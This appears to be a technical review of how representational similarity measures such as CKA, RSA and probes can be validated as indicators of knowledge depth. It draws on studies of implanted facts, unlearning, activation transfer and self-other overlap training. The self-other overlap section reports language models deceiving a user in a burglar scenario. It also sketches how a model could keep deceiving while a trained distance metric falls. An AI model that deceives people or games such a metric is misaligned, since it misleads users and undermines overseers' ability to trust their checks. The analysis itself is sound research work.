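The internal tests in *Believe It or Not* used linear probes and sparse autoencoders, not CKA or any other similarity score. The researchers trained an ordinary truth probe on layer 35 of the edited model, using 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions. They counted how often the probe classed the implanted fact as true and the correct one as false.

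By this measure, both prompting and synthetic documents succeeded for all but the most blatant falsehoods. The probe's results therefore matched the tests of generality but not the tests of resistance, because the probe gave high scores to prompted facts that the model abandoned under pressure. This may be because the probe measures how the model represents a statement while the prompt is present, which doesn't necessarily show what the model would do if someone challenged the prompt.

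In a stricter test, the researchers trained an *adversarial* probe to find any single direction that could separate implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones together in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 topics about which they had implanted nothing. They trained the probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. The implanted truths make it harder for the probe to succeed just by detecting that a fact came from synthetic documents.

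The results for synthetic documents depended on how plausible the facts were:

| Kind of fact | Example | When challenged | Ordinary probe | Adversarial probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Mostly kept | Mostly classed as true | Not detected |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly kept | Mostly classed as true | 3 of 5 not detected |
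| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly kept | Mostly classed as true | Detected |
| Blatant falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Less reliably kept | Less often classed as true | Detected |

The adversarial probe agreed with behaviour for the most and least plausible facts, but it also detected the subtle falsehoods, which the model mostly defended. A detectable difference therefore doesn't show that the model disbelieves a fact. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does. Using a sparse autoencoder to interpret the probe, the researchers found that it responded partly to how normal a statement seemed and partly to whether it was hypothetical. The probe may have been detecting traces of the documents' style.

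The success with recent events is also less impressive because many of the false versions were already plausible to the unedited model. The researchers had chosen surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, and the false version was often that the event hadn't happened. The implanted facts that best passed as genuine knowledge were therefore those that least contradicted what the model had learned.

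CKA between the whole layer before and after training would have been much too insensitive for this purpose. Suppose that c in the earlier layer (3t, c) stands for truth instead of politeness, and that training changes the model's representation of one statement in a thousand from false to true. CKA between the two versions of the layer would still be 0.99995.

### Suppressed or erased knowledge

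After unlearning, a model may fail questions about a subject because the training erased the knowledge or only suppressed it. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) used CKA and several other measures to distinguish these cases, and briefly retrained the model as a check. If a little retraining restores the lost performance, the knowledge was probably still present in some form.

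Xu and colleagues ran their main experiments on Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion parameters, and had it unlearn scientific abstracts and computer code. The basic method was *gradient ascent*, which reverses ordinary training by changing the weights so that the model predicts the chosen text less well. Variants also penalise changes in how the model handles other text. Xu and colleagues applied between 1 and 100 successive unlearning requests and varied the *learning rate*, which sets the size of each change to the weights.

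They distinguish four outcomes, according to whether forgetting is *catastrophic* and whether it is *reversible*. It is catastrophic if the model also loses knowledge it should have kept, and reversible if retraining restores the model's performance on the material it was meant to forget. Before unlearning, the model's accuracy was 78.9% on that material and 65.5% on the material it was meant to keep.

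| Outcome | Example | Forgotten material, after unlearning | Forgotten material, after retraining | Kept material, after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, not catastrophic | One request, gradient ascent with a penalty | 71.0% | About 77% | 58.5% |
| Reversible, catastrophic | 100 requests, learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.1% | 80.0% | 6.2% |
| Irreversible, catastrophic | 100 requests, learning rate 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
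| Irreversible, not catastrophic | 50 requests, changing only influential weights | 37.8% | 46.9% | 55.9% |

Developers want the last outcome, which Xu and colleagues call only "seemingly" irreversible. For that example, they retrained the model on material it was supposed to keep, not on the forgotten material. In their main experiments, retraining on just 10% of the forgotten material restored much of the performance. Accuracy on the kept material also fell by almost ten percentage points, which many developers would not accept.

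The boundaries between these outcomes are also vague. Xu and colleagues describe one run with a different method, negative preference optimisation, as mild and easily reversible. But the model's accuracy on the forgotten material was 71.6% after unlearning and 71.2% after retraining, so retraining did not improve it. They acknowledge that precise thresholds are hard to define.

Qwen-2.5-7B showed a similar contrast on mathematics. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, fell from 80.1% to zero after six requests with gradient ascent, and retraining restored it to 77.8%. After 100 requests at the same learning rate, retraining did not restore any of the lost accuracy.

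Retraining also revealed knowledge that other methods missed. After one series of 100 unlearning requests, Yi-6B scored 0% on the material it was meant to forget. Rephrasing the inputs, adding a jailbreak prompt, giving five examples or compressing the weights never raised its accuracy above 0.03%, but retraining raised it to 78.2%. Failing to elicit knowledge with prompts is therefore poor evidence that the model has lost it.

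Recovery after retraining is imperfect evidence that the specific knowledge survived. In catastrophic cases, the model can do almost nothing, and restoring its general abilities could account for much of the recovery. When Xu and colleagues retrained the same model on unrelated text, its accuracy on the forgotten material rose from 0% to 65.7%. The right baseline would be a model that had never seen that material, but training one from scratch is very expensive.

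### Did similarity predict recovery?

Xu and colleagues report that CKA between the unlearned model and the original stayed near 1 after a single unlearning request. After aggressive unlearning, it fell close to zero in most layers and stayed low after retraining. They interpret high CKA as a sign of reversible forgetting and persistently low CKA as a sign of irreversible damage.

Only scores from before retraining could predict whether a model will recover, because after retraining the model's accuracy already shows whether it has. Xu and colleagues plot CKA before retraining, but they don't set a threshold in advance and test it on new models. Their numerical argument for prediction uses a different measure, the *mean PCA distance*.

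To compute this distance, they take the two directions along which a layer of the original model varies most. They measure how far the average representation has moved along these directions, and then average the result over layers. For gradient ascent with 100 requests on Yi-6B, the results were as follows:

| Learning rate | Accuracy after unlearning | Mean PCA distance before retraining | Accuracy after retraining |
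|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 16.8% | 9.6 | 80.8% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.1% | 11.5 | 80.0% |
| 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0% | 31.7 | 79.2% |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.05% | 133.2 | 2.1% |

Accuracy had fallen to about zero at both of the highest learning rates, but the distance was four times as large in the model that didn't recover. This supports the claim that an internal measure can add information. However, the learning rate separates the two models just as well, so the distance would mainly help someone who didn't know how the developer had trained the model.

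Other results from Xu and colleagues are less favourable to the PCA distance. They tested four further unlearning methods at three learning rates each. Accuracy before retraining correctly ranked the methods by how well the model recovered at all three rates, while the PCA distance did so at only two. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with a distance of 1.26 recovered to only 43.6%, while one unlearned with a different method had a larger distance, 2.56, but recovered to 77.2%.

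Recovery also depends on the retraining data. The same unlearned model reached 67.3% after retraining on some of the forgotten material, but only 0.05% after retraining on some of the material to be kept. In both cases, the retraining data were a tenth the size of the forgotten material. Any score computed before retraining is the same in both cases, so a score can predict recovery only for a particular kind and amount of retraining. Xu and colleagues limit their claim in this way.

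The results for PCA distance also don't carry over to CKA. PCA distance measures how far the average representation moves, but CKA subtracts the average before comparing representations. If unlearning added the same vector to every representation, the PCA distance could be arbitrarily large while CKA stayed at 1. PCA distance also has no fixed scale, so a value of 30 may mean something different in two models with activations of different sizes.

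A more basic problem with the proposed interpretation of CKA is that perfect unlearning would probably leave CKA with the original model close to 1, as erasing politeness did in the earlier example. A rule that treats high CKA as a sign of suppressed knowledge would therefore classify perfect erasure as a failure. Low CKA is better evidence that much has changed, but a model can also have low CKA because it has lost most of its abilities.

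### One body of knowledge in a whole layer

Computing the score on inputs about the forgotten material makes it more specific, but not enough to show whether unlearning affected only that material. In reversible catastrophic forgetting, Xu and colleagues found that representations of forgotten, kept and unrelated material all drifted similarly. At the highest learning rate in the table, the PCA distance was 133 for the forgotten material and 121 for the kept material. Someone who saw only the first figure might think that unlearning had been selective, when it had damaged the whole model.

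Comparing the distances for the forgotten and kept material is more informative than looking at either alone. When Xu and colleagues changed only influential weights, the distance in one run was 26.0 for the forgotten material and 8.4 for the kept material, which suggests that unlearning affected the target more than the rest. Accuracy also fell more on the forgotten material (51 percentage points) than on the kept material (14 points).

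Even this comparison can't isolate a particular fact, because unlearning could also change how the model represents the style or format of scientific abstracts. To study a single fact, researchers could use matched pairs of inputs that differ only in whether they require knowing it. They would also need to show that the score changes when retraining restores that fact, but not when retraining restores only the model's ability to write sentences.

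### Similarity on problems that models fail

Unlearning studies compare a model with its earlier state. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) instead tested whether independently trained models with similar representations also reason in similar ways. The study used 16 models and 800 problems from four benchmarks on mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. Its main comparisons covered all 91 pairs of the 14 smaller models.

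CKA averaged 0.897 on the 201 hard problems (solved by at most four of the 14 models) and 0.830 on the 224 easy ones (solved by at least ten). If high similarity showed that models had learned the right way to represent a problem, we would expect CKA to be higher on the easy problems. The two largest models, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, did not change the pattern.

Usama and Chang used uncorrected CKA, which chance inflates more for the hard group because it is smaller. But the groups are so close in size that the formula for two equally similar layers gives a gap of at most 0.03, whatever the number of directions. If the easy problems must also score 0.83, the limit is about 0.015. The observed gap is 0.067, so unequal group sizes can't explain most of it.

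The scores themselves are much less certain. If each layer varied equally along 50 directions, a score of 0.83 on 224 problems would correspond to 0.79 on an unlimited number. With 400 directions, it would correspond to only 0.53. The number of directions could also differ between hard and easy problems, which would affect the gap. Null calibration within each group would correct for this.

Neighbour overlap, which is inflated far less by chance, was also higher on hard problems, at 0.645 compared with 0.584, so the models probably do arrange the hard set more similarly. But the difference could still come from which problems each set contains. For example, if the hard set has a more even mixture of benchmarks, the models could score higher on it just because they all separate mathematics problems from everyday situations.

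Comparisons within each benchmark avoid this issue but use fewer problems, so the group sizes matter more. The gap was 0.110 for science, 0.084 for misconceptions and only 0.007 for everyday situations. It reversed for mathematics, where easy problems scored 0.122 higher. Usama and Chang suggest that mathematics allows fewer correct methods, so models that succeed must work alike.

Unequal group sizes could produce the same results. Suppose two layers vary equally along 30 directions and would have a CKA of 0.70 on unlimited problems. They would score 0.88 on a group of 20 problems and 0.78 on a group of 80. If a benchmark had 20 hard and 80 easy problems, the layers would therefore appear more similar on the hard ones by 0.10, and swapping the group sizes would reverse the gap. Usama and Chang checked that their main result held with fewer problems per benchmark, but random subsets keep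 about the same proportions of hard and easy problems. Using equal numbers from each group would be a better check.

Usama and Chang explain the pattern by how models distribute their attention. In six models, attention spread over more of the input when problems were harder, with correlations of 0.41 to 0.48 in magnitude. They argue that diffuse attention mixes the input in much the same way in every model. This is plausible, but the correlation could also reflect problem length, since hard problems may be longer and attention tends to spread more widely when there are more tokens.

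Similarity also depended on the layer. Usama and Chang divided each model at the layer where a probe could first predict whether its answer would be correct. CKA averaged 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that the models encode problems similarly but produce answers differently. All these representations came from the last token of the input, so the comparison covers later layers but not later steps in a written solution. The layer where the probe first succeeds also may not be the layer where the model's answer is determined.

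### Disabling what models share

To find out whether the models used what they had in common, Usama and Chang studied information about correctness. They trained a probe on one model to predict whether that model would answer correctly, then used it to make the same prediction for another model. The probe was right 66% of the time, compared with 55% after they shuffled the correctness labels, but always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time.

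The probe's advantage over that stronger baseline is therefore only about three percentage points. The advantage was positive for 78 of the 91 pairs, so it may well be real, but it needn't come from a shared representation of whether an answer is right. If most models do badly on one benchmark, a probe could do better than guessing just by detecting which problems come from that benchmark.

Usama and Chang then removed the directions that best predicted correctness from each model's activations. On the five problems that all 14 models had solved, only 1.5% of answers changed, but five problems give at most 70 answers, so 1.5% would be about one answer. On the 224 problems that at least ten models had solved, an average of 5.5% of answers changed across eight models, with a range from 3% to 7%. This result is much more informative because it is based on 60 to 100 problems per model.

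They conclude that the models share information about correctness but hardly use it. That is a reasonable reading of the 5.5%, although it would help to know how many answers change after removing random directions. But a direction that predicts whether an answer will be correct needn't contain the answer. A student may know that a question is easy, and would give the same answer without knowing this. The low rate therefore doesn't show that the models make little use of the other information their representations share.

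The method also assumes that the relevant information lies in a few linear directions. As a check, Usama and Chang disabled individual attention heads in six models, using 30 problems that the model had solved. Disabling the most influential head changed between 20% and 63% of the answers, depending on the model. This shows that the head affects the answers, but it doesn't show that the head carries information about correctness, because disabling a head disrupts many things at once.

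Untrained networks with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained models with the same architectures, and their neighbour overlap was also higher. In Parra's experiment, however, models trained on English stories were more similar to each other than untrained models were. Researchers therefore need a new baseline for each set of models and inputs.

### Moving activations from one model to another

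Putting one model's activations into another and observing how the second model behaves tests more directly whether similar representations are interchangeable. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) reports this test on three models that generate text from left to right: Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B. A fourth model, FLAN-T5, uses an encoder that reads the whole input in both directions.

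Cárdenas Piepereit trained a small network to convert activations from the middle of one model into those of another. The test used 20 new questions, and a conversion succeeded if the converted vector was closest to the second model's own vector for the same question. Conversions between the three left-to-right models succeeded for 45% to 50% of the questions, compared with 5% by chance. Conversion from Qwen2 to FLAN-T5 did no better than chance.

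Cárdenas Piepereit next replaced one of the second model's own vectors with the converted vector while the model generated text after the prompt "Answer:". Cárdenas Piepereit then checked whether the text resembled the original question more than it resembled the other 19, using ten questions with three random seeds each, and compared the results with those from inserting the vector for an unrelated question.

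| Transfer | Finding the matching vector | Matching the generated text | Matching the text with an unrelated vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Phi-3 | 45% | 23.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2 to Mistral | 50% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3 to Mistral | 45% | 0% | 3.3% |

The converted vectors were about equally easy to match in all three cases, but they affected the generated text as intended in only one. Even in that case, the text was usually related to the question but didn't answer it. After a question about how many wheels a bicycle has, for example, Phi-3 wrote about how many legs animals have.

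The one positive result, seven successes in 30 trials, is fragile. Its p-value is 0.047 after correction for three comparisons, but the test treats the trials as independent even though each question appears three times, so the evidence is probably weaker than the p-value suggests. AI agents wrote and ran the code and did the analysis, and Cárdenas Piepereit notes that their checks were not independent. The data are public, so others can repeat the analysis.

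Cárdenas Piepereit replaced a single vector after one fixed layer, and another layer might have worked, so the negative results don't prove that Mistral can't use another model's representations. But converting a representation successfully clearly didn't guarantee the intended effect on behaviour.

Similarity scores were of limited help in predicting these results. CKA in the middle layers was 0.16 to 0.42 among the left-to-right models but only 0.013 to 0.015 between Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, which was consistent with the failed conversion between those two. But when Cárdenas Piepereit replaced Qwen2 and FLAN-T5 with untrained versions, CKA rose to between 0.81 and 0.82, while neighbour overlap fell from 0.18–0.30 to 0.05–0.06.

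Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the low CKA of the trained models to a few very large activations. The high CKA of the untrained models probably has a separate cause. Random networks tend to give different words almost perpendicular vectors, which can produce a high uncorrected CKA by chance when there are few inputs. This comparison used 24 pairs of words, so at most 48 inputs. If the untrained networks arranged the words alike, their neighbour overlap should also have been high, but it was not.

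### Training a model to make two representations alike

In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) used an internal measure as a training target, whereas the experiments above all used such measures to assess models. They wanted a model to represent itself and other people more similarly, on the theory that this would make it less likely to deceive people. The idea comes from research linking human empathy to overlap between brain activity for one's own experiences and for those of others.

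The researchers wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in who was involved. In one version, the model intended to steal an object and had to recommend a room to itself. In the other, a burglar called Bob intended to steal it and the model had to recommend a room to Bob. Training reduced the mean squared difference between the two prompts' activations at the attention output of one chosen layer.

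In the test, the model wants an expensive object for itself, and Bob asks which room it is in. Pointing him to the room with a cheap object counts as deception. Carauleanu and colleagues trained each model with five random seeds and tested each trained version on 250 variations:

| Model | Deceptive answers before | With a request to be honest | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
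| Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys-78B | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

Scores on MT-Bench, a test of general ability, changed little for Mistral and fell by about 5% for the larger models. Deception also fell in some new situations. In an "escape room" scenario, it fell to 6.6% in Gemma and 0.5% in CalmeRys, but only from 98.8% to 59.2% in Mistral. In a "treasure hunt", it disappeared in the larger models but remained at 99.7% in Mistral.

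The starting rates depend on details of the test. The workshop version of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* reports that Mistral's rate fell from 95.2% to 15.9%, while the longer version reports a fall from 73.6% to 17.3%. Both falls are large, but the exact percentages are weak evidence of how often the model would deceive people in other settings.

These results show that training on this distance can change behaviour, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. They don't show that the model became more empathetic or honest in general. The training pairs push the model to treat Bob's request as it treats its own, and it would choose the room with the expensive object for itself. In these tests, that is also the honest recommendation. A useful further test would have Bob look for the cheap object, because a model that gave Bob the answer it would give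 itself would then mislead him.

A later study, posted on an online forum, fine-tuned three open-weight models and Gemini 2.5 Pro on examples with a similar self–other framing and reported less deception. This suggests that such examples can help reduce deception, but the study measured only behaviour, so it cannot show that greater self–other overlap caused the change.

### What an optimised score can still diagnose

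The mean squared difference that Carauleanu and colleagues minimised is sensitive to differences that CKA ignores. If the representation of every prompt about Bob differs from that of its counterpart by the same vector, CKA between the two sets is already 1 before training. The mean squared difference is above zero, and training can reduce it by removing that vector. Training can also reduce it by shrinking all the activations, so a lower value doesn't necessarily mean that the model distinguishes less between itself and Bob.

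If the distance on the training prompts were still high after training, the procedure would have failed. A low distance would mainly show that the procedure reached its target, because training would favour any change that lowered the distance, whether or not it affected deception. For example, a layer might mark the difference between "you" and "Bob" with one number. If training shrank this number and the weights in later layers grew to compensate, as in the earlier rescaling of politeness, the model could deceive Bob exactly as before.

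The model could not have learned that workaround in the experiment, because the training target depended only on activations up to the chosen layer and so created no training pressure on later layers. It could learn the workaround if a developer also rewarded it for completing tasks in which deception helps. The same low distance would then be weaker evidence of honesty than in the original experiment.

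A better check is to measure layers that the training did not directly target. Averaged over the feed-forward parts of all layers, the squared difference fell by 27% in Mistral and 47% in CalmeRys but did not change in Gemma, even though Gemma's deception rate fell by more than 90 percentage points. Carauleanu and colleagues then measured the attention parts in Gemma and found that the difference fell from 11 to 7.67. The attention parts may be more relevant, since the training used attention outputs, but they chose to measure them after the original measure had shown no change.

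Another check would be to measure whether Mistral's representations of itself and Bob also stayed apart in new scenarios such as the treasure hunt, where it continued to deceive. If they did, the distance between them might help predict where the training generalises. If they moved together while the deception continued, the distance would be a poor guide to honesty, even in a model trained to reduce that distance.

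A low distance also doesn't show whether the overlap is useful or the model has lost the ability to tell people apart. To check for this, Carauleanu and colleagues gave the models a scenario in which the model and Bob had seen the same object in different places, and asked where Bob thought it was. Mistral and Gemma still answered correctly every time, while CalmeRys's accuracy fell from 100% to 95.2%.

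## How to validate a similarity score as a measure of depth

Carauleanu and colleagues had to check separately whether their models could still tell people apart, because the distance they had minimised couldn't show this. Psychologists have a similar problem with questionnaires. Nobody can observe anxiety directly, so a researcher who designs an anxiety questionnaire needs other evidence that the answers reflect anxiety and not, for example, a habit of agreeing with statements. *Construct validity* is the extent to which an instrument measures what it is supposed to measure, which is called the *construct*. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces the idea to a 1955 paper by Cronbach and Meehl and applies it to the abilities of language models. Depth of encoding is also a construct, and the same kinds of evidence apply to it.

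### Four kinds of evidence

*Measuring what Matters* (2025) lists *convergent validity*, or agreement with other measures of the same thing, as one aspect of construct validity. If "deep" means resistant to change, a fact's similarity score should correlate with how long the model keeps asserting the fact when challenged and with how much retraining it takes to remove it. Agreement between CKA and RSA is much weaker evidence, because both give most weight to high-variance directions and can be wrong for the same reason. Grujičić, a philosopher of science, argues that different similarity measures within RSA pick out different mechanisms when researchers compare image networks with brains, and that there is no basis for choosing between the measures. For depth, a behavioural test could provide one.

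*Discriminant validity* means that the score doesn't just track something else. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which examines 56 benchmarks, warns that a single dimension of general ability may drive performance on many of them, whatever each is supposed to measure. How often a concept appears in the training text could similarly drive its similarity score. Suppose this frequency has a correlation of 0.7 with the similarity score and also with resistance. Frequency alone would then produce a correlation of 0.49 between the score and resistance, so an observed correlation of 0.5 would be almost no evidence that the score measures resistance.

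A researcher needs a theory to decide which correlations to expect. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) recommends writing down a network of predicted relations, for instance that reasoning scores should correlate with working memory but not with social intelligence. For resistance, a researcher might predict that the score rises with the amount of training on a fact, falls if the fact contradicts what the model has already learned, and stays the same when the test sentences are paraphrased.

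*Criterion validity* is agreement with an outside standard. Most tests of similarity measures have no such standard, but Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, found one in phonetics. The two lowest resonances of the vocal tract give each vowel a position on a plane, and standard signal processing can recover them from a recording without using any of the models under test. Khaous and Wisniewski used RSA to compare the distances between vowels on this plane with the distances in 27 representations, for 15 languages. These are some of the median scores:

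| Representation | RSA with the acoustic distances |
|---|---|
| The acoustic distances themselves | 1.00 |
| Trained speech and audio models | 0.90 |
| Spectral features computed without training | 0.85 |
| Untrained networks | 0.50 |
| A model trained on images | 0.33 |

The controls make the other scores interpretable. Features that involve no learning also reach 0.85, so a trained model's score of 0.85 may not be due to training.

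Trained models had an advantage of about 0.05 over spectral features. Choosing different vowels, without changing how many, shifted the gap between two representations by 0.146 on average, while changing the number of vowels had almost no effect. A depth score could depend just as heavily on which concepts a researcher tests, and testing more concepts of the same kind wouldn't reveal this.

Khaous and Wisniewski also point out that a reliable criterion can still be wrong. When they split the recordings in half, the two halves gave almost identical acoustic distances, with a median reliability of 0.997. But if their software consistently misread a resonance, the error would appear in both halves. Similarly, a language model that judges whether another model has abandoned a belief might count every cautious answer as abandonment, in which case its judgements would be consistent but would measure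 caution.

Finally, a depth score should have *added value* over simpler measures. Suppose a similarity score and a linear probe's accuracy each correlate at 0.5 with resistance and at 0.8 with each other. Probe accuracy alone explains 25% of the variation in resistance, and the two together explain 28%. The similarity score would be valid in the sense of predicting resistance, but there would be little reason to compute it.

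### Decodable and used

Philosophers have proposed a criterion for the sense of depth that concerns use. On this view, activity represents a property only if an observer can decode the property from the activity, and the activity affects behaviour in the way its supposed content predicts. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) turns a version of this criterion into tests for language models. A layer must carry information about the property, which a probe can check. The model must also use that information for its task, so removing only that information from the activation should make performance worse.

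Harding adds that a layer must be able to *misrepresent* the property. Suppose BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has taken "waltzes" for a verb. If so, changing the representation from verb to noun should correct the judgement. This test is demanding because random damage to a layer can easily worsen performance but will rarely correct a specific mistake.

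*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the misrepresentation requirement and objects to tying the definition to a particular task, because doing so makes claims about representation less general. Naming the task is still helpful in a study of depth, since a model may use a fact when answering direct questions but not when making plans. A definition that ignored the task would confuse whether a model uses a fact with how generally it uses it.

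Information can be decodable from a representation without affecting the model's behaviour, and the reverse is also possible. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image networks that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the representations of patches showing objects changed the network's count, although probes could recover little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes could decode the count accurately from those patches, but replacing their representations no longer affected the network's answer.

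In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) place RSA on the decoding side of this divide. RSA tests whether two systems hold similar information in a similar format, but the systems may not use that information even though they could. To test actual use, they point to *stitching*, in which researchers transplant activity between networks, as Cárdenas Piepereit did, and measure how well the receiving network performs. A similarity score might still predict use well enough that researchers need not intervene on every concept, but this would have to be tested.

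Interventions are also an imperfect criterion. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang et al., 2026) describes experiments on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing one brain region disrupted singing at once, while permanent damage to it caused only a temporary deficit. Similarly, when researchers ablate some attention heads in a language model, later components may make up for part of the loss, by an amount that varies from input to input. A single ablation can therefore understate how much a model normally relies on a component. Researchers can partly address this by predicting specific effects, for example that removing a model's representation of politeness should change the tone of a recipe but not its ingredients.

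### Control tasks

The criterion also requires that a probe reads the property from the model and hasn't learned it from the training labels. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests this with parts of speech, such as noun and verb. In its *control task*, every word in the vocabulary gets one of 45 tags at random and keeps it in every sentence, so a probe has to memorise the tags word by word. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

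On the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a difference (selectivity) of 26.0 points. A small neural network used as a probe was about as accurate on the real tags (97.3%) but reached 92.8% on the random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5. On the second layer, the linear probe was slightly less accurate on the real tags (96.6%) but more selective (31.4), so a researcher who used raw accuracy to locate the concept would have picked the first layer instead of the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify individual words, which helps with both tasks.

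*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random tags must come from the probe alone. Its method scored 74% on a control task, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. A likely explanation is that the representation identifies each word, and the word determines its random tag, so some of the information comes from the representation.

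Later methods use more specific baselines. *Conditional probing* (2021) measures how much a representation adds to a baseline, such as the identity of the word. It gives one probe both the baseline and the representation, gives another only the baseline, and measures the difference in their performance. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts control tasks to a case where position is the main confound. Its probes predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will produce the right answer when researchers transplant them. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers in the main analysis still beat this control. Barez and colleagues still present the original method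 as a standard baseline.

The same idea works for similarity scores, even though they involve no training. In the earlier test set, where 90% of cooking requests were polite and 90% of travel requests were blunt, the network (3t, 0) had a CKA of 0.64 with the politeness labels although it didn't encode politeness, and the network (3t, c) scored 0.70. If we shuffle the labels only among requests on the same topic, both networks score 0.64, so the difference between real and shuffled labels is 0 for the first network and 0.06 for the second. With a thousand sentences, the second network's shuffled score would typically vary by only about 0.0015, so a difference of 0.06 is clear evidence of something beyond topic.

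### A procedure

Suppose that a developer implants facts in a language model and wants a similarity score to predict which of them will survive argument. The score is the debiased CKA between a layer and labels that mark which statements agree with the implanted fact. The developer could validate it as follows:

1. *Name the sense of depth and choose its criterion.* Here the sense is resistance, and the criterion could be the share of ten scripted challenges after which the model still asserts the fact. The implanting and unlearning experiments provide other possible criteria. Mechanistic Validity's *Dependency Order*, part of an online guide to testing claims about how networks work, advises defining the construct before choosing instruments and stating a numerical threshold that would count against the claim.

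2. *Fix the layer, token and measure on separate concepts.* The same applies to null calibration and to the design of matched statements. If the developer tried 20 unrelated scores that had no connection with resistance, the best of them would have an average correlation of nearly 0.4 with it on 24 concepts. The final test must therefore use concepts that played no part in the choice.

3. *Include concepts known to be absent and concepts known to be firmly held.* For absent concepts, the developer can score the same statements in a copy of the model that never saw the training documents. Even this copy will separate "bake the cake at 450°F" from "bake the cake at 350°F", because the numbers differ. For firmly held concepts, the developer can use facts that the model defends against every challenge, such as Paris being the capital of France. A useful score should separate the two groups, though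 this is a low bar because intermediate cases are harder.

4. *Vary depth deliberately.* The developer could train the model on 400, 4,000 or 40,000 documents per fact, choosing at random which facts get more. Otherwise the most plausible facts might also get the most training. But the amount of training is a cause of depth, not the same thing as depth. In Lampinen and colleagues' networks, the easy feature's variance kept growing long after the networks had mastered it. So the score should also predict resistance among facts with the same amount of training.

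5. *Predict the criterion for held-out concepts.* The developer fits the relation between score and resistance on some facts, then predicts the resistance of others without adjusting anything. Holding out only some of the statements about each fact isn't enough, because the prediction could then rely on peculiarities of that fact.

6. *Compare the score with a linear probe and with plain questioning.* Plain questioning could be as simple as asking about the fact once and then asking "Are you sure?". If that predicts resistance equally well, the developer doesn't need access to the model's activations. A similarity score has more to offer where answers are uninformative, as in Xu and colleagues' model that answered nothing correctly after unlearning but recovered after brief retraining.

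7. *Repeat the test on a second input distribution and a second model family.* The developer should keep the same choices and the same fitted relation. In Khaous and Wisniewski's study, the ranking of models held up under different analysis choices, but the ranking of languages did not. A depth score might similarly rank facts correctly within one model but be useless for comparing models.

The order of the steps matters mainly because it keeps the results from influencing each choice. For example, a developer who defined resistance after seeing the scores could pick a test that agreed with them.

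### How many concepts are enough

The sample size in this procedure is the number of concepts, not the number of sentences. Using more sentences makes each concept's score more precise, but it doesn't add more concepts for testing whether the score predicts resistance.

Suppose that the score and the criterion have a correlation of 0.5 across 24 held-out concepts, the number of facts in the main experiments of *Believe It or Not*. The usual way to find a confidence interval is to convert the correlation r to

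z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)),

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n concepts. For r = 0.5, z is 0.549. With 24 concepts, the 95% interval is 0.549 ± 1.96/√21, or 0.121 to 0.977. Converting back gives correlations from 0.12 to 0.75.

These correlations are easier to interpret as the chance that the higher-scoring of two concepts is also the more resistant. If the score and the criterion are roughly normally distributed, that chance is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, which is 67% for r = 0.5.

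| Concepts | 95% interval for an observed correlation of 0.5 | Chance of ranking two concepts correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.12 to 0.75 | 54% to 77% |
| 50 | 0.26 to 0.68 | 58% to 74% |
| 100 | 0.34 to 0.63 | 61% to 72% |
| 400 | 0.42 to 0.57 | 64% to 69% |

With 24 concepts, the score could be barely better than chance at ranking pairs, or good enough to be useful. With 100, it's clearly better than chance but would still rank more than a quarter of pairs wrongly. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the typical error in predicting a single concept's resistance by only 13%, compared with guessing the average every time. This might be enough to decide which facts to examine first, but not to certify that a model has lost dangerous knowledge.

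Showing that the similarity score adds information beyond the probe takes more concepts than showing that it correlates with resistance. In the earlier example, where the score and the probe had a correlation of 0.8 with each other, the score's correlation with resistance after accounting for the probe would be only 0.19. With 24 concepts, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.24 to 0.56. Distinguishing an observed value of 0.19 from zero would take more than 100 concepts.

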